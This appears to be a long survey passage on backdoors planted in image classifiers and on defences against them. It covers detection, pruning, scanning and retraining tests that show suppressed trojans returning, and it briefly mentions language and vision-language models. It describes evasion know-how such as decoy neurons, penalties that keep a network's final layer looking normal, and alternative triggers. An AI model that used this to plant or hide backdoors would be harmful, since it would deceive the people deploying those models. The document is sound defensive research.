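Here $x_i^l$ is what layer $l$ computes for clean picture $i$, and $x_{t,i}^l$ is what it computes for the same picture with the trigger. If the trojan depends on this one direction, removing the direction should disable it. They chose the direction from one layer, $\hat r$, and changed the weight matrices $W$ that write to the tokens:

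$$W_{\text{new}}=W-\hat r\hat r^{\top}W.$$

With $\hat r$ scaled to length 1, the new weights can no longer produce any output along that direction. Across 33 networks, average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Accuracy on pictures with the trigger rose from 2.1% to 64.7%. Part of the remaining gap to clean accuracy is probably due to the trigger distorting the picture. Only the blended trigger on CIFAR-100 still worked.

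The evidence that a single direction carries most of these trojans is stronger than a correlation, because changing the weights changed the behaviour. Calculating the direction requires the trigger, so the method isn't a practical defence.

Karayalçin and colleagues also tried a test that needs neither the trigger nor any pictures. It checks whether the early layers' weights line up unusually well with the output weights of one class. The test easily detected WaNet and another subtle attack, BPP, but gave borderline results for a sample-specific trigger and missed visible patches. So triggers that are hard to see can be the easiest to find in the weights. A likely reason is that a subtle change spread across the picture can be recognised in each token separately, so the network detects it in earlier layers. An attacker who controls training could probably evade the test.

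Low poison rates were less effective in these transformers. At 1%, some of the trojans reached an ASR of only about 40% to 70%.

Patches may also behave differently in transformers. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, found that when a vision transformer was trained with a patch at one position in the image, the patch also worked at neighbouring positions, while in a convolutional network its effect depended on position. They attribute this to how tokens exchange information. But they compared a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with a large pretrained transformer on ImageNet, using patches of different sizes and strengths, so architecture may not be the whole explanation. By varying the position during training and optimising the trigger along with the network, they made a faint patch work at any position, with an average ASR of 99.13%.

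### Planted trojans and real classifiers

How realistic these experiments are depends mainly on the attacker's access. To reach a poison rate of 10% in LAION-400M, an attacker would need to poison about 40 million pictures, a thousand times as many as $60 would buy. A company that trains the network itself could easily poison 10% of the data. Digital triggers such as WaNet's also require the attacker to alter the picture before it reaches the classifier, which is easy for someone who uploads a file but harder for someone standing in front of a camera. However, WaNet still had an ASR of 96% when Nguyen and Tran photographed 50 warped pictures on a screen.

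None of these papers reports a trojan planted in a deployed image classifier. In 2022, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues looked for signs of poisoning by searching for domains that had new owners and now served different pictures. In one older dataset, they found one suspicious domain, whose new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, they checked a few thousand of the domains with changed pictures and found nothing malicious. This is only weak evidence that trojans are rare, because the search covered just one way of planting them, and a successful trojan gives the classifier's owner little reason to look for it.

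Classifiers can have similar weaknesses even when nobody has planted a trojan. Tao and colleagues searched 56 normally trained models from the internet, 40 of them for images, and found 315 trojan-like weaknesses, with at least one in every model. In one ImageNet network, adding a patch of about 22 × 22 pixels, less than 1% of the picture, made the network assign 93.8% of the 50,000 validation pictures to a single class. An attacker who can examine a model may therefore not need to poison it, and a working trigger in a deployed classifier wouldn't prove that someone had tampered with the training.

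## Experiments that detect or remove trojans

A defender can look for a trojan in the training data, in the trained network, or in the images the network receives in use. A company that trains its own classifier has the data. Someone who downloads a model has its parameters and perhaps a few hundred clean images, while a customer who pays for online access sees only the model's outputs. For each situation, researchers plant a trojan, apply a defence, and compare attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy before and after. Most of the well-known methods date from 2018 to 2023. Their scores are out of date because attacks have changed, but newer defences still build on the same mechanisms.

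### Filtering the training data

In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) filter out poisoned pictures by examining the features that a network has learned. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of planes with a trigger and labels them "bird". The network can fit these labels only by responding strongly to the trigger, so the poisoned pictures all differ from real birds in the same way. This shared difference causes unusually large variation in the features within the class.

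1. Train a network on all the data, including the poisoned pictures.
2. For each class, record the output $h_i$ of a late layer for every picture, and subtract the class average $\bar h$.
3. Find the direction $v$ along which these outputs vary most (the top singular vector).
4. Give each picture the score $\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$.
5. Remove the highest-scoring pictures from each class, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned pictures expected, and train a new network on the rest.

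If nine clean pictures lie at 0 along $v$ and a poisoned one lies at 10, the average is 1, so each clean picture scores $(0-1)^2 = 1$ and the poisoned one scores $(10-1)^2 = 81$. The square matters because the sign of $v$ is arbitrary. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), which uses spectral signatures to protect models that many parties train together, leaves out the square and flags only high scores, which works only if the sign of $v$ gives the poisoned pictures high scores.

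Tran and colleagues added 250 poisoned pictures to a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000, about 0.5% of the whole training set. In one run with "deer" as the target, filtering reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 99.3% to 1.1%, while clean accuracy stayed at 92.7%. A network trained without the trigger also classified 1.0% of the pictures with the trigger as deer, so almost nothing remained of the trojan. In another run, the filter missed 57 of the 250 poisoned pictures, but ASR still fell from 74.2% to 2.0%. The filter discards 375 pictures from each of the ten classes, about 7% of the data. Most of them are clean, but discarding them had little effect on clean accuracy.

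The filter needs the two groups' features to be far enough apart. Tran and colleagues prove that it can separate the groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least $6\sigma^2/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share of the class and $\sigma^2$ is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The proof therefore requires the averages to be about $11\sigma$ apart when 5% of the class is poisoned, and about $35\sigma$ apart when 0.5% is. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, though it suggests that an attacker can hide better by poisoning fewer pictures, as long as the classifier still learns the trojan. Some later attacks also use triggers whose features overlap with those of clean pictures.

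### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender without the training data can search for the trigger itself. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) proposed a search based on how much of a picture has to change for the network to assign it to a given class. In a network with a trojan, a small patch is enough to move any picture to the target class, while moving every picture to some other class should take a much larger change.

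For each class $t$, they look for a pattern $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_x L\big(\theta,\,(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta,\,t\big)+\lambda\|m\|_1.$$

The first term is small when the network assigns the altered pictures to class $t$. In the second term, $\|m\|_1$ is the sum of the mask values, which measures how much of the picture the pattern covers. The search adjusts $\lambda$ so that the network still assigns more than 99% of the altered pictures to class $t$.

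The defender then checks whether one class has an unusually small mask. Suppose a network has seven classes, with mask sizes of 12, 50, 56, 60, 66, 70 and 78. The median is 60. The distances from it are 48, 10, 4, 0, 6, 10 and 18, and their median is 10. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 14.8, which is on the scale of a standard deviation for normally distributed data. The first class therefore has an anomaly index of $48/14.8=3.2$. Neural Cleanse flags a class with a small mask if its index exceeds 2, so it flags this one.

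Neural Cleanse computed an anomaly index above 3 for all six trojaned networks in the main test and below 2 for their clean counterparts. However, in a network that recognises 1,283 people's faces, it also flagged 23 harmless classes.

Wang and colleagues remove the trojan by adding the reconstructed trigger to a fifth of a sample of clean pictures, keeping the correct labels, and fine-tuning the network on the sample for one pass. On GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs, with a poison rate between 10% and 20%, this reduced ASR from 97.4% to 0.1% and clean accuracy from 96.5% to 92.9%. Fine-tuning on clean pictures alone left ASR at 95.7% and reduced clean accuracy to 92.0%. So removing the trojan required the reconstructed trigger, while the loss of clean accuracy probably came from the fine-tuning itself.

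The search can also find a pattern that works but isn't the attacker's trigger. In one face-recognition network, the reconstructed pattern was about a tenth of the size of the real trigger and in a different place. Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons in one layer, starting with those that responded most to the reconstructed pattern. This cut the pattern's ASR to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who didn't know the real trigger would have seen only the 10.1% figure. Unlearning reduced the real trigger's ASR to 3.7% in the same network.

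### Why a patch search misses other triggers

Neural Cleanse finds a trojan only if the target class needs an unusually small mask. A solid patch of 4 × 4 pixels has a mask size of 16, while a blended pattern covering a 32 × 32 picture at 10% strength has a mask size of $0.1\times1{,}024$, or about 102, although it is much harder to see. The target class won't stand out unless a small part of the pattern is enough to switch on the trojan. Large patches cause the same problem. On the traffic signs, the reconstructed trigger stopped standing out once the real one exceeded 14 × 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture.

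No fixed $m$ and $\Delta$ can reproduce a warping trigger such as WaNet's. The search pastes one fixed pattern onto every picture, but a warp moves the pixels already there, so each new value depends on the neighbouring pixels in that picture. The search may still find another pattern that leads to the target class, but that pattern need not be especially small. Sample-specific triggers cause a similar problem.

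An attacker can also defeat the comparison between classes by planting many trojans. Once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own triggers, small masks were no longer rare enough to count as outliers. The search for triggers still worked, so a cautious defender could inspect every reconstructed pattern or make the model unlearn them all.

If a trigger works only on pictures from one class, the defender also has to adjust the search to cover every pair of source and target classes. This multiplies the computation by the number of classes unless a shortcut is available. Wang and colleagues' modified search detected such a trojan in a test on handwritten digits.

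### Pruning

A defender can also remove the neurons that carry the trojan without reconstructing its trigger. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) relies on the finding that some neurons respond to a trigger but are almost inactive on clean pictures. The defender runs clean pictures through the network, ranks the neurons in its last convolutional layer by average output, and removes them one by one, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean pictures has fallen by a set amount, such as 4 percentage points. The defender then fine-tunes the smaller network on clean pictures.

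Pruning and fine-tuning deal with different attacks. Fine-tuning alone leaves a neuron unchanged if it is inactive on every clean picture, because its gradient is zero. Pruning alone fails against an attacker who expects it. Such an attacker can train a clean network, remove its inactive neurons, plant the trojan in the remaining ones, and then put the inactive neurons back as decoys. In a face-recognition network prepared this way, pruning reduced clean accuracy to below 23% before it disabled the trojan. Fine-tuning works well in this case because the neurons that carry the trojan are also active on clean pictures.

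Against an ordinary trojan in the face-recognition network, fine-pruning reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 0% and left clean accuracy at 97.8%. The attacker had added sunglasses as a trigger to photographs of 180 of the 1,283 people. But fine-tuning alone gave the same result, so this experiment doesn't show that pruning helps.

Liu and colleagues' experiment on a traffic-sign detector provides better evidence about fine-pruning. The training set included a poisoned copy of every picture, so half of it was poisoned, and the attacker aimed to cause any wrong answer rather than a particular one. The attack's success was measured as the relative loss of accuracy caused by the trigger. Fine-tuning reduced this loss from 99.1% to 92.1%, while fine-pruning reduced it to 28.8%. Fine-pruning also raised accuracy on clean images from 84.9% to 87.3%.

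A neuron's inactivity on clean images isn't a reliable sign of a trojan. *Marksman Backdoor* (2022) describes an attack that lets the attacker choose any target class at test time. When inactive neurons were pruned to remove this trojan, accuracy on clean images fell by more than the attack's success rate did at every level of pruning.

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, instead look for neurons that cause errors when slightly disturbed. They multiply each neuron's weights $w$ by $1+\delta$ and its bias $b$ by $1+\xi$, choosing the changes that most increase the loss on clean pictures. Trojaned networks made more errors than a clean one when disturbed by the same amount. In most of these errors, the networks predicted the attacker's target class, although none of the pictures contained the trigger.

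Their method, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), gives each of the $n$ neurons a mask value $m$ between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha L(m\odot w,b)+(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^n}L\big((m+\delta)\odot w,(1+\xi)\odot b\big)\Big].$$

The first term preserves clean accuracy. The second lowers the mask values of the neurons that do the most damage when disturbed, and ANP then removes every neuron with a mask value below 0.2. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters but only 4,810 neurons, so a small set of clean images is enough to choose the mask values.

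Wu and Wang compared the methods on CIFAR-10, using 500 clean images and each attack's default settings. The table gives clean accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) in per cent. Input-aware triggers are a kind of sample-specific trigger.

| Defence | Patch: clean | Patch: ASR | Blended: clean | Blended: ASR | Input-aware: clean | Input-aware: ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.73 | 99.97 | 94.82 | 100.00 | 93.89 | 98.49 |
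| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 90.48 | 11.70 | 92.12 | 47.17 | 88.68 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.02 | 87.23 | 2.95 | 88.98 | 10.20 | 84.85 | 1.70 |
| Fine-pruning | 92.18 | 5.34 | 92.40 | 65.39 | 91.57 | 20.73 |
| ANP | 90.20 | 0.45 | 93.44 | 0.46 | 92.62 | 0.88 |

ANP has the lowest ASR for all three triggers and loses little clean accuracy except with the patch. However, the result depends on settings that a defender would find hard to check. Increasing the search for a damaging disturbance from one step to ten raised ASR for the blended trigger from 0.5% to 31.3% with $\varepsilon=0.4$, but reduced it from 65.2% to 0.9% with $\varepsilon=0.1$. Wu and Wang suggest that defenders plant a trojan themselves and use it to choose the settings. This is sensible, but it works only if the unknown trojan responds similarly to those settings.

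### Fine-tuning and distillation

The effect of plain fine-tuning depends heavily on how far it moves the parameters. In the table above, doubling the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, cut ASR for the blended trigger from 47% to 10% but lowered clean accuracy by another three points. In Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign test, one pass of fine-tuning barely weakened the trojan. A claim that fine-tuning does or doesn't remove trojans is therefore hard to interpret without the learning rate and length of training.

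Several later methods change what fine-tuning optimises. I-BAU searches for one pattern $\delta$ that makes the network misclassify as many clean pictures as possible, and trains the network to ignore it:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta,x_i+\delta,y_i).$$

This resembles adversarial training, except that every picture receives the same change, as with a fixed trigger. When I-BAU updates $\theta$, it also estimates how the most damaging pattern would shift in response. The formula describes a faint pattern added to every picture much better than it describes a warp.

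FT-SAM, a sharpness-aware method, disturbs the parameters instead of the picture:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta+\epsilon,x_i,y_i).$$

A trojaned network already has a low loss on clean pictures, so plain fine-tuning tends to change its parameters only a little. FT-SAM searches for parameters whose loss stays low under any small change, which can require a larger update. Like ANP, it tests how the network responds to a disturbance, but it updates the parameters and keeps all the neurons.

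Feature shift tuning replaces the final layer's weights $w$ with random ones and trains the whole network with an extra penalty:

$$\min_{\theta,w}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(\theta,w,x_i,y_i)+\alpha\langle w,w^0\rangle,\qquad \|w\|_2=C.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters of the earlier layers, and $w^0$ for the original final weights. The penalty favours new weights that point away from the old ones, so the earlier layers have to change their features to keep clean accuracy high. The fixed length $C$ stops training from reducing the penalty just by rescaling the weights.

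*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) tested all three methods and ANP on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, at poison rates including 5% and 10%. All four methods brought the attack success rate very low, but brief retraining on a few poisoned images restored the trojans.

Neural attention distillation, from 2021, uses two copies of the trojaned network. The defender fine-tunes one copy on clean pictures and uses it as a teacher for the other. At several layers, the method adds up the squared outputs of all the channels at each position to map where the layer responds most strongly. It scales the maps to the same overall magnitude and trains the student to match the teacher's maps while still classifying clean pictures correctly. If the trojan made a layer respond too strongly in one corner, and fine-tuning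 weakened that response in the teacher, the student should learn the weaker response. The method is limited by how well fine-tuning cleans the teacher, since a teacher that still contains much of the trojan is a poor model to copy.

### Scanning a model without pictures

Trigger reconstruction is too slow for a website that hosts thousands of shared models. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, May 2026) reports that Neural Cleanse, a trigger reconstruction method, takes more than eight days on a network with 250 classes. The paper introduces DFBScanner, which examines only the parameters of the final layer.

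For features $h$, the classifier's final layer gives class $i$ the score $w_i\cdot h+b_i$. During training, every poisoned picture pushes the target class's score up, which changes its weights $w_t$ or its bias $b_t$. Some trojans raise the average weight, while others mainly raise the bias or produce a few extreme weights. DFBScanner therefore combines several statistics of each class's weights and bias and checks whether one class looks unusual. On a benchmark with more than 5,000 trojaned models, it detected 97.17% of them and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models, taking about one millisecond per model.

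HTell, another scanner from May 2026, feeds random numbers into the last part of the network in place of features. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* that trojaned networks tend to give the target class abnormally high scores on such input. If the last part is a single layer and the random numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average score for a class is its bias plus half the sum of its weights. HTell therefore partly measures the same anomaly as DFBScanner, but it needs only the scores and also works when the last part has several layers. It detected 99.03% of more than 6,000 trojaned models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of more than 700 clean ones, taking about 13 milliseconds per model.

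These results are strong across many triggers and architectures, including vision transformers, but false alarms can still outnumber real finds, as with detectors of attacked pictures. If 50 of 10,000 shared models contained a trojan, HTell would raise about 210 false alarms. That is manageable if a slower method then examines the flagged models. An attacker who controls training and knows about the scanners is a harder problem, because they could add a penalty that keeps the final layer looking normal. High detection rates on existing attacks are weak evidence that the scanners would catch such an attacker.

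### Cleaning pictures with only the model's answers

Someone who can only send pictures to a classifier can't repair it, but can try to remove the trigger from each picture before sending it. TRIM, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy introduced in *Beyond Small Patches* (September 2026), does this in four steps.

1. A segmentation model divides the picture into regions. TRIM ignores any region that covers more than a quarter of the picture, because it is probably the main subject or the background.
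2. TRIM paints over one of the remaining regions with plausible content and sends the new picture to the classifier.
3. If the classifier's answer changes, TRIM marks the region as suspicious. It repeats this for the other regions.
4. TRIM paints over all the suspicious regions in the original picture and accepts the classifier's answer to the result.

It also stores the features of regions it has already checked, so that it can recognise a familiar trigger without repeating the test.

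Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report that TRIM achieves an ASR as low as 1.16% and clean accuracy of up to 87.87%, but these figures come from different attacks. For a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 with a 10% poison rate, TRIM reduced ASR from 99.01% to 1.16% and clean accuracy from 92.03% to 82.53%. For a blended trigger, clean accuracy was 87.87% and ASR was 6.13%. Over five CIFAR-10 attacks, average ASR fell from 97.94% to 3.77% and average clean accuracy from 91.89% to 85.83%.

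Clean accuracy falls because painting over part of a normal picture can also change the answer. If all errors are equally harmful, TRIM is worth using on these averages only when more than about 6% of incoming pictures contain the trigger. This threshold assumes that every attack TRIM stops leads to a correct answer, and it would be higher otherwise.

TRIM also needs the trigger to occupy a region that it can paint over. The main experiments used triggers of 3 × 3 pixels, even for the blended attack, so they didn't test a faint pattern spread over the whole picture. They also didn't test warping, which has no separate region to remove. Of the triggers tested, input-aware ones were the hardest to remove, and TRIM reduced their ASR only from 98.12% to 16.34%. In Wu and Wang's experiment, plain fine-tuning reduced ASR for input-aware triggers to about 1%. The networks differ, so the figures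 aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that a trigger that is hard to find in a picture can still be easy to remove from the parameters.

Two triggers in one image can make TRIM less effective, because the classifier's output stays the same when TRIM paints over only one of them. In a test with two triggers, TRIM still reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 91.56% to 3.45%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't claim that this result is guaranteed for other combinations.

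### Blind tests and human tests

Developers usually test detectors on trojans they planted themselves, which makes it easy to tune a method to the test. TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA began in 2020, used hidden test models to avoid this. The US standards agency NIST hosted a public leaderboard for the programme. TrojAI concentrated on finished models because organisations that use someone else's model often can't inspect its training data.

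*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches to detection. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the defender had other models for comparison, but it became much less effective on large, complex ones. Trigger reconstruction needed far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. DFBScanner and HTell, which appeared after the programme ended, use only the final layers and have much better reported results, but on benchmarks that their own developers assembled. A blind test would show whether they have overcome the problem with large models.

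Detectors that worked on images often failed on language models, and adapting them took substantial work. TrojAI added trojan removal to its goals in 2022. The teams' methods could reduce the threat, but Reese and colleagues conclude that removing trojans completely without harming normal performance is still an unsolved problem. Like Tao and colleagues, they found weaknesses similar to trojans in normally trained models.

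The Trojan Detection Challenge, a 2022 competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, tested both detection and attack. In one track, participants had to tell trojaned image classifiers from clean ones. In another, they were given networks known to contain a trojan and had to identify each one's target class and trigger location. In a third, they had to plant trojans that detectors would miss.

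A defender may also want to know what the trigger is, for example to search for it in stored pictures. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper and co-authors tested whether interpretability tools, which are meant to show people what a network responds to, can help identify triggers. They planted twelve trojans in an ImageNet classifier, using patches, changes of artistic style and natural objects as triggers. They then showed people images that the tools had generated from the network and asked them to choose the trigger from a list. With the best tool, people chose correctly only about half the time, and style triggers were especially hard to identify. They also tested tools that highlight the parts of a picture that most affect the network's answer, but these often failed to highlight the trigger in pictures that contained it.

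## Tests of whether a removed trojan is gone

Most removal experiments end once the attack success rate (ASR) is close to zero, but the trigger can still have a large effect inside the network at that point. Suppose a network scores a dog picture 5 for "dog" and 1 for "bird", the target class. The trigger adds 8 to the "bird" score, so the network answers "bird", by 9 to 5. If a defence cuts the trigger's contribution from 8 to 3.5, the network answers "dog", by 5 to 4.5, and ASR on such pictures falls from 100% to 0%. A little more training or a slightly different trigger could make the network answer "bird" again.

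Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for this remaining effect directly. They took the neurons that respond most to the trigger and measured how similar their activity on triggered pictures was in different networks. If $S_D^l$ is the similarity in layer $l$ between the defended network and the trojaned one, and $S_C^l$ the similarity between a clean network and the trojaned one, their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over layers of

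$$\frac{S_D^l-S_C^l}{1-S_C^l}.$$

The coefficient is 1 for the trojaned network and 0 for a clean network. A layer with similarities of 0.8 and 0.2 scores 0.75. The coefficient stayed high in defended networks whose attack success rate was almost zero. This suggests that the trojan was dormant but doesn't prove it, since a defence that changes few parameters will leave much of the network's activity unchanged. Testing the network's behaviour gives better evidence.

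### The retraining test

Min and colleagues retrained defended networks on a very small amount of the original poisoned data. On CIFAR-10, they used 1,000 pictures for five epochs (passes through the data). One to ten of the pictures had the trigger and the target label, and the rest were clean to preserve accuracy on normal pictures. At a poison rate of 5%, the attacker had used 2,500 triggered pictures to plant the trojan.

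The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on a ResNet-18, in per cent, before and after retraining. The sample-specific trigger is the hidden string of text. BTI-DBF reconstructs the trigger and trains the network to ignore it.

| Network | Patch | Blended | Sample-specific | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered pictures used | 5 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Never trojaned | 0.6 → 0.2 | 0.9 → 8.1 | 0.6 → 1.3 | 0.8 → 1.3 |
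| Cleaned with the true trigger | 0.9 → 1.1 | 3.4 → 4.9 | 0.5 → 2.5 | 0.5 → 0.4 |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 4.2 → 100 | 0.3 → 54.9 | 0.4 → 82.7 | 0.9 → 97.9 |
| I-BAU | 1.6 → 100 | 5.8 → 100 | 1.6 → 94.0 | 2.5 → 99.3 |
| FT-SAM | 2.1 → 100 | 2.0 → 78.9 | 4.8 → 72.2 | 3.1 → 97.9 |
| Feature shift tuning | 0.8 → 100 | 0.8 → 99.9 | 0.6 → 85.5 | 0.4 → 90.4 |
| BTI-DBF | 1.1 → 100 | 0.0 → 99.8 | 2.5 → 68.6 | 2.6 → 100 |

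Min and colleagues report an average "recovery" of about 82% for adversarial neuron pruning and 85% for feature shift tuning across their main experiments. Those figures match the average attack success rate after retraining in their detailed results. The increase from before retraining is slightly smaller, at about 80 and 84 percentage points.

The trojan didn't always come back. When the original poison rate was 1%, retraining after adversarial neuron pruning raised the blended trigger's attack success rate from 0.3% to 0.8%. In ResNet-50, a larger network, the patch trigger's attack success rate reached only 17.9% after I-BAU and retraining.

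### Why the test needs two controls

Attackers also plant trojans by training on triggered pictures, so a rise in ASR could mean that the network has learned a new trojan. But the never-trojaned network was trained on the same pictures, and its ASR ended at 8.1% or less, so this training was not enough to plant a working trojan from scratch. The defended networks ended at least 47 points higher with the same trigger, most likely because part of the trojan had survived.

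The test works only with a small number of triggered pictures. Min and colleagues warn that using ten patch pictures instead of five would significantly raise a clean network's ASR, and the test would then no longer distinguish the two cases. The 8.1% for the blended trigger, after a single triggered picture, is already a little high.

The other control is a trojaned network that Min and colleagues fine-tuned on pictures with the real trigger and their correct labels. No ordinary defender could do this, but the control shows that a network can pass the test even if it once had a trojan.

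This control is weaker because the network was trained to give the right answer when the trigger is present. Retraining has to undo that training too, so a low ASR might reflect learned resistance to the trigger and not the absence of a trojan. The never-trojaned network is therefore the better standard for judging whether a trojan is gone. It would also be useful to test a never-trojaned network that has gone through the same defence, since pruning or fine-tuning might make a network learn any trigger faster. That effect seems unlikely to explain gaps of 47 to 100 points, though.

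A few poisoned examples can also restore trojans in language and vision-language models. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) found that five restored a trojan in a language-model add-on within one epoch, and *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a high attack success rate after retraining on as few as 50.

### Paths between networks

To explain these results, Min and colleagues mixed the parameters of the trojaned network, $W_0$, with those of the defended network, $W_1$:

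$$W_t=(1-t)\,W_0+t\,W_1.$$

At $t=0.3$, for example, each parameter is 70% of its trojaned value plus 30% of its defended value. They measured ASR at many points along this path. With the usual defences, ASR rose above 20% in mixtures where the trojaned network's share was more than half. With true-trigger cleaning, it stayed at 2% or less until that share passed about 80%.

They think the usual defences stop too early, when ASR is nearly zero but the parameters are still close to a region where the trojan works, so a short retraining takes them back there. This is plausible, but a straight line is only one route between two networks, and retraining doesn't have to follow it.

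Path-aware minimization (PAM), their remedy, also serves as a test of this explanation. It goes as follows.

1. Reconstruct the trigger with BTI-DBF, add it to some clean pictures, and keep their correct labels.
2. From the current parameters $W$, move a distance $\rho$ back towards the trojaned network, to $W+\rho\,\frac{W_0-W}{\|W_0-W\|_2}$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at that point, on these pictures and ordinary clean ones.
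4. Use that gradient to update $W$ itself, and repeat from step 2.

The trojan is stronger at the point in step 2 than at $W$, so training can keep correcting the network after the ASR of $W$ has dropped. A larger $\rho$ should push the network further from the trojaned one and make the trojan harder to restore. For the blended trigger, raising $\rho$ from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced ASR after retraining from 33.3% to 2.7%, while clean accuracy before retraining fell only from 94.0% to 93.3%. At 0.9, the figures were 0.3% and 92.0%.

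Across the four attacks in the table, PAM's average ASR was 2.2% before retraining and 4.6% after. Clean accuracy was 92.7%, about two points below that of the trojaned networks. On CIFAR-100, average ASR after retraining was 1.0%. On Tiny ImageNet it was 7.5%, although the paper's text puts PAM below 4.5% on all three datasets. Clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell from 73.1% to 68.2%. Min and colleagues varied $\rho$ by attack on CIFAR-10, which a defender facing an unknown trojan couldn't do. They suggest choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a set minimum, which doesn't require knowing the attack.

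PAM did much worse when Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran the retraining test on a broader set of ten attacks, including several whose trigger features overlap heavily with those of ordinary pictures. Their paper, *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, also introduced BI-BAU, which searches for changes that activate the trojan but leave a picture's main content intact, then trains the network to classify the changed pictures correctly. The table gives averages in per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the highest ASR for any one attack in the last column.

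| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR before | ASR after | Highest ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 97.0 | – | – |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 86.3 | 17.1 | 51.4 | 99.3 |
| PAM | 83.1 | 12.9 | 45.2 | 82.5 |
| BI-BAU, target class unknown | 84.2 | 3.9 | 12.5 | 33.8 |
| Cleaning with the true trigger | 87.4 | 0.4 | 10.0 | 70.8 |

PAM relies on reconstructed triggers, which are poor for some of these attacks. BI-BAU does nearly as well on average as cleaning with the true trigger, but it lowers clean accuracy by about six points. It was also less reliable in a vision transformer, where the patch trojan returned to 55.0% with the same version.

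The 70.8% in the last row comes from Refool, an attack that adds a faint reflection to the picture. This result suggests that training on the true trigger isn't a perfect standard for trojan removal. Either that training didn't fully remove the trojan, or the retraining pictures were enough to teach it again. Clean networks generally didn't learn trojans from the retraining, which favours the first explanation, but only retraining a clean network on the same Refool pictures could settle the question.

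### Is the evaluator too strong?

Someone who can retrain a network has far more power than an attacker who can only send it images. Min and colleagues concede that changing a defended network's parameters is not practical for a real attacker. On this view, a trojan that returns only after retraining is harmless in most deployments.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues describe a common sequence in which a company downloads a pretrained network, runs a defence on it, and then fine-tunes it for its own task. This fine-tuning matches the retraining test only if the attacker gets a few triggered pictures with the target label into the company's data. That is easy if the data come from the web, because one to ten such pictures in 1,000 were enough to restore the trojan.

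The test is also useful even if nobody could carry it out as an attack, because it shows whether a defence has removed the trojan or only suppressed it. A suppressed trojan may come back in ways the defender hasn't considered. Both Min and colleagues and Zhu, Liang and Wu also reactivated trojans without changing the defended network's parameters. They queried the network to work out how to adjust the triggered pictures. Some developers now report such tests for their own methods. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) found that reactivation ASR stayed below 50% in only half of its traffic-sign tests.

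### Alternative triggers

A defence may also disable one trigger and leave others that work. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, used the averaging method of Karayalçin and colleagues to find the direction $d$ in which the original trigger shifts a network's features. They then searched for a small L∞ change to each picture that maximises

$$-L(\theta,x,y_t)+\beta\,\langle\varphi(x),d\rangle,$$

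where $y_t$ is the target class and $\varphi(x)$ the picture's features. The first part favours the target class, and the second favours changes that affect the features in the same way as the trigger.

The paper tests this on CIFAR-10 networks with four kinds of trojan. After BAN, a defence that fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons, the original triggers had an attack success rate (ASR) of 9% to 21%, but the alternative triggers reached 74% to 87%. After neural attention distillation, the ranges were 8% to 10% and 63% to 85%. The ASRs for the alternative triggers are high, but lower than the figure of over 90% in the paper's introduction.

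It's less clear that the alternative triggers use the trojan. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have almost no robust accuracy at an L∞ limit of 8/255, so a search for changes that lead to one chosen class could succeed on a network that never had a trojan. Abad and colleagues confirmed that the original triggers don't work on clean networks, but they don't report the same control for the alternative triggers, which also need it. The search aligns the features with $d$, but a clean network may have a similar direction that leads to the target class.

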